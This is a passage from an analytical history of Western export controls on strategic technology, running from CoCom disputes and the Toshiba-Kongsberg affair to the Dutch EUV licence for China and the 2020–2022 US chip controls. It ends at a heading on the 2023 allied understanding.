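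The United States was also asking for many exceptions to the rules it wanted others to keep. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed the consent of all the others. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and in 1978 the United States accounted for 500 of the 1,035 approvals. A possible innocent reason, according to the 1979 study, is that American firms led the world in computers, which were often on the list. Many Europeans suspected that Washington wanted to get into the market first. A US National Academies panel looked for evidence of this in Europe and Asia and found none, according to its 1987 report, *Balancing the National Interest*.

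The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992) that American conduct explains much of CoCom's success and failure. In his view, Washington could not lead through wealth and power alone, but also had to persuade its allies that each listed item mattered militarily and hold its own exporters to the same rules. By his account, it did this badly in the 1970s. In the 1980s it did better with the strategic list, but it also tried to wage a wider economic war on the Soviet Union that the allies had never agreed to.

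### The Siberian gas pipeline

The worst quarrel of the decade was over a pipeline from the Siberian gas fields to Western Europe, for which European firms had contracts to supply pipe, compressors and turbines. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. American officials also proposed adding such equipment to CoCom's list, but the allies resisted. The 1987 panel thought the proposal a mistake because it would have used CoCom, which existed to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, to punish Soviet behaviour.

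The American ban did not stop the pipeline, since European firms could make much of the equipment themselves, some of it to American designs. In June 1982 the Reagan administration therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms manufacturing under American licences. The administration saw this as a way to stop allies from undermining its sanctions. Europeans objected that an American president was cancelling contracts between European companies and their customers. They also pointed out that Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers were still selling there.

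European governments told their firms to honour the contracts. Britain had a law for the purpose, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, under which ministers could forbid companies to obey such foreign orders. (The European Union later adopted a similar law, the Blocking Statute.)

The dispute reached a Dutch court over a fairly small order of 2,400 strings of geophones, which pick up vibrations in the ground and are standard equipment in the search for oil and gas. Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, a French company, had agreed to buy them from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the delivery terms named the Soviet Union. Sensor then refused to deliver because of the American embargo, and the buyer sued.

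On 17 September 1982, the District Court at The Hague held in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* that Dutch law governed the contract, because the company that had to deliver the goods was Dutch. But a court may sometimes respect another country's compulsory rules if the contract has a close enough connection with that country, so the court also considered whether international law allowed the United States to impose the embargo on Sensor.

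A state may generally make rules only for its own territory, but international law recognises some exceptions, and the court tested the embargo against each that might apply. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad. Washington treated Sensor as American because Americans owned it, but the court held that a company formed under Dutch law and based in the Netherlands was Dutch, and noted that the two countries had accepted this test in a 1956 treaty. A state may also act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or credit, such as counterfeiting its currency, but the court did not think the embargo's foreign policy aims qualified. Under the "effects doctrine", a state may act when conduct abroad has direct and unlawful effects on its territory. The court could not see what such effects the United States would suffer if a non-American company sold non-American goods to the Soviet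 Union, and it ordered Sensor to deliver.

The ruling left open whether Washington may control a foreign product because it contains American parts or technology, which is the basis of its present claims over Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment. The court did not have to decide that question because the American claim over Sensor rested on ownership and the geophones had not come from the United States. A Dutch judgment also could not protect the American parent from penalties at home, so a subsidiary in Sensor's position had to break either Dutch or American law.

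Reagan lifted the measures in November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic goods and to study their trade with the East, but the French government denied joining any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline. Washington got very little from asking its allies to give up large contracts for a policy they did not share.

The same governments were meanwhile agreeing to stricter controls on military technology. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and others followed in 1983 and 1985. Members added machine tools, robotics, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and some software to the list, settled a ten-year argument about computers by removing controls on the simpler ones, and gave the Paris headquarters more resources. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they had also accepted a ban on exceptions for the Soviet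 Union. The 1987 panel concluded that nobody in the alliance had seriously questioned the principle of denying the Soviet military Western technology. This fits Mastanduno's argument. The allies accepted the costs of a control when they could see the military reason for it, whereas the pipeline dispute was about gas.

The allies continued to resent the American practice of requiring a licence when a foreign company re-exported American goods or parts. The 1987 panel met strong opposition to it in every country it visited in Europe and Asia, out of proportion to the burden on firms. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to pass blocking laws like Britain's. Foreign companies often ignored the requirement, especially when the American content was small. The panel thought the practice ineffective as well as offensive, because distant American officials were unlikely to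 stop a bad sale that an ally's own officials could not, and because Soviet buyers could get equally good equipment with no American content. It recommended relying on the allies' own controls, which it called reasonably effective.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

That same year, the failure of two allied control systems became public. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, wanted machines that could cut large propellers very smoothly, because smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which then approached Toshiba Machine, a firm 50.8 per cent owned by Toshiba Corporation.

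Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million in a deal that King's College London dates to April 1981. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Its cutting head moved along nine axes at once, which let it follow the curved surface of a blade. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls and the software. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, each with five axes, for $10.7 million. The first two machines were in place in Leningrad by December 1983, and the second group was working by late 1984.

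CoCom's rules banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that the first four machines were a simpler two-axis model and would help a civilian power plant in Leningrad. It disguised the later ones as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for less advanced equipment. Both governments approved the exports based on these descriptions. MITI had 43 people working on export controls, and Japanese officials usually trusted what big companies told them.

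There are two accounts of how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported them to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sales. Both may be true, and in neither did routine licensing checks uncover the sales. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine in May 1987. Toshiba Corporation said it had known nothing of the sales before then, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Donald Zoeller, an American lawyer who headed an investigation, told the Christian Science Monitor that the sales had approval at the highest level of Toshiba Machine.

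Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales, or 12 per cent of its exports. C. Itoh, the large trading house that had brokered the deal, lost the right to sell machine tools there for three months. Executives at both Toshiba companies resigned. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager, but King's College London reports that the firm's ties to the state made investigators reluctant to pursue the case further.

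American politicians were furious, and some smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press. In late June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment that would have banned most imports from the whole Toshiba group for two to five years. The ban also threatened the many American companies that bought from Toshiba. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) reports that electronics firms warned the ban would cost them millions of dollars, and that industry officials thought the warnings were making Congress reconsider.

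The Reagan administration opposed the ban. In a statement of 18 September 1987, the White House blamed weak national control systems and said that allied governments had to repair them (Reagan Library, 1987). The administration also said, in a paper held in the CIA's archive, that mandatory sanctions would invite retaliation and reduce foreign support for joint controls. In the spring of 1988, the secretaries of state and commerce and the deputy defence secretary threatened a veto if the Senate's version survived (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

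Congress settled for less in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. Reagan put the sanctions into effect that December through an executive order (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a customs law website). For three years, the United States banned imports of goods made by Toshiba Machine or Kongsberg's trading company and barred its government from buying from those two firms or their parents, with exceptions for some defence goods and other cases. Toshiba Corporation could still sell to American consumers and businesses. For future cases, the act barred companies convicted of selling embargoed goods from the American market for two to five years.

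Japan had tightened its system well before that. By September 1987 it had raised criminal penalties, introduced stricter licensing and required companies to set up their own control procedures. Norway was then about to put a comprehensive new law to its parliament. A second National Academies panel visited Tokyo in 1990, and its report, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), found that MITI's control staff had grown from 43 to 106. Customs officers made special checks on about 450,000 export licences in 1989 and physically inspected a quarter of those shipments. Before the affair, officials had mostly checked that the paperwork was in order, but afterwards they also asked what the product was and who would use it. American businesspeople in Japan told the panel that Japan might be the best CoCom partner the United States had.

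The reasons given for Japan's change to its export rules were that it wanted to avoid more trade friction with the United States, that the Toshiba affair had embarrassed it badly, and that some officials had become worried about security. It is hard to say how much the threat of sanctions contributed, because Japan changed the rules while Congress was still debating sanctions and Japanese police were uncovering a serious crime. The sanctions came too late to have caused the first reforms. Japan's government asked Reagan to veto the sanctions, and its officials said that stopping sensitive exports was their job and that punishment by Congress would set back their work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

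The damage done by the machines is still disputed. King's College London cites allegations that the sales made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and did between $1 billion and $100 billion of harm to the US Navy, a range so wide that it mainly shows nobody knew the true figure. The 1991 panel, which had access to classified evidence, wrote that the new propellers had substantially reduced the American ability to detect and track Soviet submarines, and that the case was perhaps the most damaging illegal sale of the decade. That judgement deserves weight, but the panel did not publish the evidence behind it.

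Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of this machinery ended up in military plants, where it helped to make submarine propellers and nuclear weapons. If the findings are right, Toshiba's eight machines were part of a much larger supply, and Congress punished only the two companies it knew about. That makes it harder to blame Toshiba for everything. The timing also casts doubt on the largest estimates of the damage, because the Leningrad plant had only two of the Toshiba machines running at the end of 1983, and it takes time to make propellers and fit them to a fleet.

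Like the free-rider in the earlier example, Toshiba Machine took an order that its competitors had to refuse. But the Japanese government had agreed to the ban and believed it was enforcing it. An American licence requirement on foreign sales would have had the same weakness as MITI's, because American officials would have read the same false description.

### Easier licences for countries outside CoCom

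Countries outside a joint ban could also undermine it. In 1984 CoCom governments began a "Third Country Initiative" and divided up the work of approaching these countries. Apart from the European neutrals, they were most concerned with the newly industrialising economies of Asia. A SIPRI paper on South Korea's controls notes that CoCom had paid little attention to South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan in its early decades because they could not make the goods it wanted to restrict. By the 1980s they were able to make such goods.

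CoCom asked these countries to do five things: issue import certificates and verify deliveries, control re-exports of goods from CoCom countries, control exports of their own products on CoCom's list, cooperate in checks on buyers before and after a sale, and help with enforcement. Controlling exports of their own products was the hardest demand. The 1987 panel found that the agreements with the European neutrals covered selected goods of CoCom origin but in most cases left out goods the neutrals made themselves. Sweden and Switzerland had limited some of their own exports in 1951, but the 1979 study for Congress called their cooperation informal and somewhat unpredictable.

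Washington offered easier access to American technology in return for stronger export controls. In 1985 Congress amended Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which covered negotiations with other countries, to promise that any country with controls comparable to CoCom's would receive the same licensing treatment as a CoCom member. American officials used this promise in negotiations and granted the benefits in stages as a country made progress. The benefits included general licences, which let American firms ship certain controlled goods without applying each time. Washington also promised to process applications within 15 days, unless officials asked for 15 more, and allowed some American goods to be re-exported without its approval.

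Switzerland received its first benefit in June 1986. Sweden, Finland, Singapore and Austria followed in the second half of 1987. The 1991 National Academies report lists nine benefits, and by the end of 1990 Switzerland and Finland had all of them except a new licence that was not yet in force. Austria expected to catch up with them shortly. Sweden had three, Singapore had two, and South Korea was still waiting for its first.

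The same panel compared how the Commerce Department treated six of these economies. The figures below are for individual licences to export American goods to them.

| Economy | Arrangement with Washington | Approved in 1987 | Approved in 1989 | Refused in 1989 | Average wait in 1989 (working days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Informal | 2,470 | 1,637 | 1 | 9 |
| Finland | Informal | 831 | 565 | 1 | 9 |
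| Austria | Informal | 891 | 531 | 4 | 13 |
| Singapore | Memorandum, 1987 | 1,560 | 1,294 | 3 | 10 |
| South Korea | Memorandum, 1987 | 3,177 | 4,017 | 0 | 11 |
| Taiwan | None | 4,855 | 4,960 | 12 | 17 |

Taiwan had no agreement and no formal system of controls, yet Washington refused only 12 of nearly 5,000 licence applications for exports there. The main disadvantage of having no agreement was that licences took about a week longer than they did for Switzerland. The panel therefore called the American threat to withhold technology "hollow". Carrying it out would have hurt American exporters, who received licences for some $12 billion of goods for Taiwan in 1989, and Taiwanese buyers could have found other suppliers. Sweden had been in a much weaker position in 1950, when Washington held back radar stations that Sweden needed.

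Refusal rates probably understate the value of section 5(k), because its best benefits removed the need for a licence. Between 1987 and 1989, the number of individual licences fell by about a third for Switzerland and Finland and by 40 per cent for Austria, but rose for South Korea and Taiwan. This fits the idea that the benefits were saving the three European countries paperwork, although the rapid growth of the electronics industries in South Korea and Taiwan would also explain some of the difference.

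The reward was also smaller because only Washington offered it. Other CoCom governments gave cooperating countries no special benefits, and most of them hardly restricted sales of controlled civilian goods to countries outside the bloc, so a country that refused to cooperate could go on buying from them. Few of these governments pursued agreements of their own, partly because they disliked asking other states to control re-exports for them. Japanese officials told the 1991 panel that they preferred not to have such agreements with their Asian neighbours, even though about 40 per cent of Japan's export licences were for South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

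### What South Korea agreed to

South Korea signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States in 1987 and amended its trade law that year to provide for export controls, but its parliament did not ratify the memorandum until 1989. South Korea was due to receive two of the benefits in late 1990, 15-day processing and a general licence for sales to its government agencies. It would get more only as it put the agreement into practice. The State Department refused to let the 1991 panel read any of the agreements, so the panel had to judge them from officials' descriptions.

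When the panel's delegation visited Seoul in February 1990, it found that the talks on section 5(k) were less advanced than American officials had been told. In both South Korea and Taiwan, it heard detailed plans for a control system, but also that local products were not sophisticated enough to need controlling. It often saw little sign that the plans were being carried out. The delegation also found CoCom-restricted computers openly on sale in much of Asia, and officials in each place it visited blamed other Asian countries for goods reaching the Soviet bloc.

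South Korea was slow to cooperate because its officials worried about North Korea, and about the Soviet Union chiefly as the North's arms supplier. They also saw Eastern Europe as a possible market for consumer goods, and hoped better relations with Moscow and its allies would reduce their support for the North. The 1991 National Academies panel thought Asian governments generally cooperated to raise their international standing and to placate Washington on one trade issue while arguing with it over others, such as import quotas and intellectual property. By the rough test of free-riding suggested earlier, South Korea was closer to a country that did not share the American view of the threat than to one that shared it and avoided the cost.

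Officials at South Korea's trade ministry were more interested in joining CoCom than in having a memorandum with Washington. Membership would let South Korea ask the other members to embargo North Korea, argue for lifting controls on goods it wanted to sell, and enjoy the prestige of belonging to a club of advanced countries. Cooperating countries outside CoCom had no vote on its control lists and needed a member to present their requests for exceptions. The panel expected these countries to become less willing to cooperate as they made more valuable products, and recommended letting those that cooperated fully observe CoCom's work and contribute to its lists.

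The panel judged that the whole effort had achieved "only limited success". Goods still reached the Soviet bloc through third countries in 1990 because some governments lacked trained staff and serious penalties, some did not feel threatened, and the trade was profitable. The United States had more success with the industrialised European neutrals, which had cooperated for decades without formal agreements, than with the Asian governments that had signed them.

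South Korea eventually built an export control system that satisfied the United States. On 21 March 1994 the Clinton administration recognised South Korea as a cooperating country, which let American firms ship it nearly all CoCom-controlled goods under one general licence, according to the US government news summary *U.S. Relaxes Technology Export Controls for South Korea* (1994). CoCom ceased to exist ten days later. While its members were planning a successor, the countries that had cooperated fully from outside CoCom asked to join the working groups on the successor's guidelines and control lists, according to a British diplomatic file summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 4-6 from FCO 177-1303* (2023).

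## The EUV machine the Netherlands did not license, 2018–2020

EUV lithography was on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government was free to grant one, because each member of the arrangement decides on applications itself. In April 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine, according to a Nikkei report that the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports* summarises. ASML has never publicly named the customer. The Dutch government granted the licence.

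Much of what happened next is known from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a January 2020 article that relies largely on anonymous sources. By its account, the American campaign against the sale began in 2018, after the Dutch had approved it. Over the following months, American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch and examined whether American law would let them block the sale outright.

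The most obvious legal route was the 25 per cent de minimis threshold. Two sources told Reuters that the Commerce Department audited the $150 million machine, and one said its American content fell below the threshold. Most of the parts came from Europe, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), an article in the optics trade press.

Only one source described the result of the audit, but the rest of the American campaign is consistent with that account. Washington kept asking the Dutch to stop the sale, which it would hardly have needed to do if it could have blocked the sale on its own. By November 2019 the Commerce Department was also considering a lower threshold for some cases.

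### The approaches to Rutte

Officials from the US Defense Department explained the security risks to their Dutch counterparts, including at meetings in the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Three sources told Reuters that Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale during a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019. In public, Pompeo asked only that allies do nothing to endanger "our shared security interest", and did not mention chipmaking equipment.

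Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and White House officials gave Rutte a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump raised the sale himself.

By then the licence had expired unused, on 30 June 2019, and ASML had applied for a new one. The Dutch foreign ministry normally considers renewals within eight weeks, but its public database showed no new licence in that time. Reuters reports that the government decided against renewal shortly after the White House visit, and concludes that the pressure "appears to have worked".

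The dates support that conclusion only in part. The intelligence report may explain why no second licence followed, but it cannot explain why ASML had not shipped the machine by the end of June, because Rutte received the report 18 days later. The Dutch had approved the sale before the campaign began and stopped approving it afterwards, which is better evidence of American influence. ASML had apparently expected the renewal, since its chief executive, Peter Wennink, was surprised at how long it was taking.

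The Dutch government was also rethinking its China policy in those months, but it seems less likely that it would have changed its mind without American help. In January 2020 Bas Knoop, in the Dutch business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, described the China strategy the government had produced the previous spring as a rather watery compromise between security and economic interests. It is harder to tell whether Rutte gave way to pressure or found the intelligence convincing, because the report is still secret. If the intelligence convinced him, he was not doing Washington a favour, because the Netherlands had come to share the American view of this machine.

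### A decision nobody announced

ASML and the Dutch government both presented the delay as ordinary licensing. When Nikkei reported in November 2019 that ASML had held back the delivery, a company spokeswoman called this a misreading. She said ASML "just follows the law" and could not ship while the government was processing its licence request. SMIC said the delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage. A spokeswoman for the Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that granting such licences was a matter of sovereign discretion.

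This became harder to maintain in January 2020, when the American and Chinese ambassadors both spoke to *Het Financieele Dagblad*. WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) quotes the American, Pete Hoekstra, as calling EUV "particularly sensitive technology that does not belong in certain places". The Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, accused the Dutch of politicising trade under American pressure and warned that relations would suffer if this went on. Knoop pointed out that the Americans could also harm ASML economically if the government granted the licence.

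Nearly every party in the Dutch parliament agreed that the Netherlands should decide for itself. Arne Weverling, of Rutte's own party, said the minister did not need ambassadors for that. Kees Verhoeven, whose party was also in the governing coalition, was less confident and compared his country to a ping-pong ball. He wanted the cabinet to agree a common line with Germany and France, so that Dutch trade policy would not shift with pressure from one great power or another.

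Sigrid Kaag, the minister for foreign trade, answered questions about ASML in a committee debate on 29 January, recorded in the *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Mustafa Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat, asked whether she had raised the case in the European Union and had any support there. Kaag replied that the case would be important for a European discussion of technology and security whatever its outcome. She said the government was not naive but was weighing the application "by the usual route", and that she would not say more until later.

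Kaag said little more in public that year. In September the committee asked for a written account of the licence. On 27 October she replied in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Kaag, 2020) that the cabinet never gives information about pending applications. She made a single exception because this application was especially important, and attached a confidential annex that only members of parliament could read. The government was therefore still treating the new application as open sixteen months after the first licence expired.

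Leaving the application open suited the Dutch government. It kept the machine out of China without a refusal that Beijing could retaliate against or ASML could challenge. It also required no new law or public change of policy, since EUV machines already needed a licence. Like Sweden in 1951, the government could restrict trade as the Americans wanted and still describe its policy as independent.

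This arrangement left Washington uncertain, because the Dutch had promised nothing, as far as is publicly known, and could have approved the application at any time. It also covered only one machine, so American officials would have to persuade the Dutch again for each further product they wanted to stop.

Agreeing also cost the Netherlands unusually little. Wennink told reporters in January 2020 that the delay would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances, because the company could sell the machine to another customer. ASML had sold 26 EUV systems in 2019 for €2.8 billion, or about €108 million each, so one machine was worth less than 1 per cent of its total sales of €11.8 billion. It had also taken €6.2 billion of new EUV orders that year. The Dutch were giving up far less than the 10 that country B earned from its sales in the earlier example. They could also be sure that nobody would backfill,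 since no other firm made the machine. In 2019 Washington was asking about only one order, though losing the Chinese market for EUV permanently would cost ASML much more.

### The Huawei rule

The United States was having similar trouble with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 114 of its affiliates on the Entity List, so that suppliers needed a licence to sell them American goods. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon could still design chips and send the designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies. The most important foundry was TSMC in Taiwan. Most products that foreign manufacturers made with American equipment did not fall under American export law, according to *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei*, a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

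Officials first considered lowering the de minimis threshold, and in February 2020 newspapers reported a plan to require American licences for chipmaking equipment with American parts. Shares in chip companies fell. Weverling and a party colleague, Dennis Wiersma, asked the Dutch government whether it was acceptable for Washington to protect its strategic interests at the expense of Dutch companies. In the answers, published as Weverling, Wiersma and Kaag (2020), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Kaag would not comment on unconfirmed reports and preferred to wait for a formal American position. She said that countries were free to add national controls to those they had agreed in Wassenaar, and that members of the World Trade Organization could justify them by their essential security interests. No EU member had a rule like the American one, and the Netherlands did not plan to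 introduce one.

In 1982 European governments told their firms to ignore American orders. Kaag made no such threat in her answers, and said that Dutch companies had probably needed American licences before under the existing rule.

President Trump opposed the lower threshold, worrying publicly that such measures would hurt American industry. The plan then seems to have gone no further, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”*. On 15 May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule instead. It accused Huawei of "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the 2019 listing, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020).

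The new rule covered chip designs that Huawei or its listed affiliates produced with certain American software or technology. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US restricts export to Huawei of certain items*, it also covered foreign-made chips if they were the product of a Huawei design and the plant that made them, or a major component of that plant, was the product of certain American software or technology. Chipmaking and testing machines counted as major components.

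Suppose HiSilicon designed a phone processor and TSMC made it in Taiwan. The chip met the first condition because the design was Huawei's, and the second because TSMC's fabs used etching, deposition and inspection machines from American firms. TSMC therefore needed an American licence to deliver the chip to Huawei, even though no American company had made, bought or sold it. A lower de minimis threshold would not have had this effect.

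The rule took effect at once, but chips already in production could ship until 14 September 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products*. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, after 15 May and told investors in July that it did not plan to deliver wafers to Huawei after the September deadline.

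Huawei could still have bought standard chips designed by other companies, since these did not meet the first condition. In August BIS removed that condition, and the rule then applied to foreign-made chips from plants with American tools whenever Huawei was a party to the sale or the chips were going into its products, whoever had designed them.

TSMC obeyed because it could not run its fabs without American machines, and the US government can bar a company that breaks its export rules from buying American goods. Washington had lacked that advantage in the Siberian pipeline dispute. It had not found a comparable legal hold on ASML in 2019 either, because the audit showed that too little of an EUV machine was American. The Huawei rule depended instead on the equipment a factory used, and almost every advanced chip factory in the world used American equipment.

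Skadden (2020), another law firm, observed that the rule seemed to spare American chip companies, which used the same foreign foundries as Huawei. TSMC could keep filling their orders with the same tools. However, American suppliers had needed licences to sell to Huawei since 2019, so Washington was not asking TSMC to give up a customer that American firms could still supply freely.

Skadden also warned that foreign chipmakers might in time look for equipment from non-American suppliers. The rule worked only as long as foundries needed American tools, and it gave them a reason to reduce that need, though this would be hard to do quickly. But the rule widened the risk that Allen and Benson later saw in a ban on machine sales, because companies outside China would also buy Japanese and Dutch substitutes.

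### The machines that were still for sale

Neither measure did much to stop Chinese fabs from buying DUV machines. Immersion machines were not on the Wassenaar list, so ASML could ship them to China without the kind of licence that had held up the EUV sale. The Huawei rule restricted business with one company, so a fab could still buy equipment to make chips for others. Reuters reported in January 2020 that ASML expected its Chinese sales to rise that year with or without the EUV licence, because it was still shipping older equipment.

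These purchases mattered more after Huawei lost TSMC. Huawei needed a manufacturer that Washington could not cut off so easily, and SMIC could make advanced chips by using multiple exposures on immersion machines. The two American successes of 2019 and 2020 gave Huawei and SMIC good reason to work together, using Dutch machines that no government had yet restricted.

Chinese fabs without EUV machines also relied on American tools. Making advanced chips with older lithography machines takes additional exposures, each of which requires more etching and often more deposition, so these fabs had to buy more of the tools that Lam and Applied Materials sell. A 2024 question in the Tweede Kamer included the complaint that Chinese firms could make advanced chips only by combining ASML's older machines with very advanced American etching technology, and that Washington had let American firms keep selling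 this technology after pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV. The claim that only American etching technology made this possible is overstated, since Tokyo Electron also makes etching tools. But in 2020 American toolmakers could still sell most of their machines to Chinese fabs, and the loss of EUV had increased demand for those machines.

Washington then turned to the older DUV lithography machines. In 2022 a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether Don Graves, the American deputy commerce secretary, had on 1 June requested a ban on DUV sales, in addition to what the member called the "already existing export ban" on EUV. The Dutch government replied that the conversation was confidential.

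## The October 2022 controls and the 2023 understanding with Japan and the Netherlands

By the autumn of 2022 the Dutch government had still not agreed to restrict DUV machines, and the Biden administration went ahead without it. On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted almost everything that American firms and engineers could contribute to advanced chipmaking in China. It also limited sales of AI chips and supercomputer parts, but the restrictions on fabs were the ones that concerned Japan and the Netherlands.

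### What the United States restricted

BIS first had to define an advanced fab, and it set a threshold for each of the three main kinds of chip. A fab in China counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance from one line of the circuit to the next);
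- NAND, the storage memory in phones and drives, with 128 layers or more.

NAND makers stack memory cells on top of one another, so BIS measured their progress in layers.

Under the end-use rule, a seller needed a licence for any item under American jurisdiction that it knew would help make chips in such a fab, including items that otherwise needed no licence for China. If the seller could not find out what a fab made, it still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. A Chinese company that kept its production secret therefore lost access to American tools even if it made only old chips.

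BIS also created a new equipment category, 3B090, for the eleven kinds of machine that needed a licence for any buyer in China. All eleven deposited thin films, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. The category did not cover lithography machines, etchers or cleaning tools, although American firms now needed a licence to send those to an advanced fab. BIS expected only about 50 licence applications a year for the machines in 3B090.

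Two further restrictions targeted the ways a Chinese fab might replace American machines. Sellers needed a licence to supply anything for building chipmaking equipment in China. Americans, whoever employed them, needed a licence to ship foreign-made items to an advanced Chinese fab, help others ship them, or service them there. An American engineer working for ASML or Tokyo Electron could no longer repair a Dutch or Japanese machine in SMIC's 14-nanometre fab without a US licence.

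BIS's exception to its presumption of denial, for fabs that belonged to firms from trusted countries, mattered most to South Korea.

In the October 2022 rule, BIS used new foreign direct product rules to cover AI chips that foreign firms made with American technology, but it did not do the same for foreign chipmaking machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore still sell most of their equipment to any fab in China, provided the equipment had little American content and no American employee took part.

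### Acting before the allies

American officials had pressed the Netherlands and Japan for restrictions well before October, according to *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023), a New York Times report. CSIS gives two reasons why the United States stopped waiting for them. Chinese chip companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation let them stockpile more. Washington also wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

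Acting first had a price in the negotiations. In the earlier example of two selling countries, B does best when A bans its own sales and B promises only not to fill the gap. After 7 October, Japan and the Netherlands were in roughly that position. They already had whatever security the American ban provided, and Washington could not plausibly threaten to withdraw it. On the other hand, nobody could say that American toolmakers were still selling what Washington wanted others to withhold, as the Europeans had said about grain in 1982. (They could say it about older tools, which American firms went on selling to older fabs.)

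American companies disliked the United States acting alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on the October rule and answered those about chipmaking equipment a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many commenters noted that Congress had stated a preference for multilateral controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Others agreed with the aim but warned that foreign customers would "design out" American parts. BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait and that it was acting in anticipation of agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. That was optimistic, because Russia could veto any addition to the Arrangement's control lists.

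The worry about backfill came from experience. BIS says that it dropped its control on plasma etching machines in 2015 because firms in countries outside Wassenaar were selling them, and that it had given up its controls on deposition tools partly for the same reason. It said that this time only Wassenaar members could supply the most precise etching tools. A ban by a small group of countries could therefore work, but only if the group included Japan.

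Allen and Benson estimated that Dutch and Japanese firms could have undone the policy in a year or two, assuming that these firms already had closely related skills. They believed that none of the eleven listed machines had a foreign substitute, but some firms that commented on the rule disagreed. One told BIS that non-American makers might already offer tools like those in the first entry, which covered cobalt plating. Commenters also objected that other entries described tools available abroad that ordinary fabs used for older chips. BIS accepted one such objection and dropped a cobalt-deposition tool that fabs used widely at 65 nanometres.

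The commenters had an interest in looser rules, but BIS's concession suggests they were partly right. A year or two is probably too short for machines that foreign firms would have had to invent, since a competitor needs time to develop a tool and prove it in a customer's fab, though it may be too long for machines those firms already sold.

Dutch and Japanese firms also worried that foreign competitors would take their place if they left China, and that they would lose their technological edge over time, Benson told the New York Times. In lithography the obvious competitor was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading maker of lithography machines, though CSIS estimated that its DUV scanners were more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones. In December 2022 BIS put SMEE on the Entity List, which made it harder for the firm to buy foreign light sources, mirrors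 and other parts. CSIS thinks this probably helped persuade the allies to join. If so, Washington was in effect compensating the Dutch and Japanese firms for lost sales by holding back the company most likely to win them.

### The understanding of 27 January 2023

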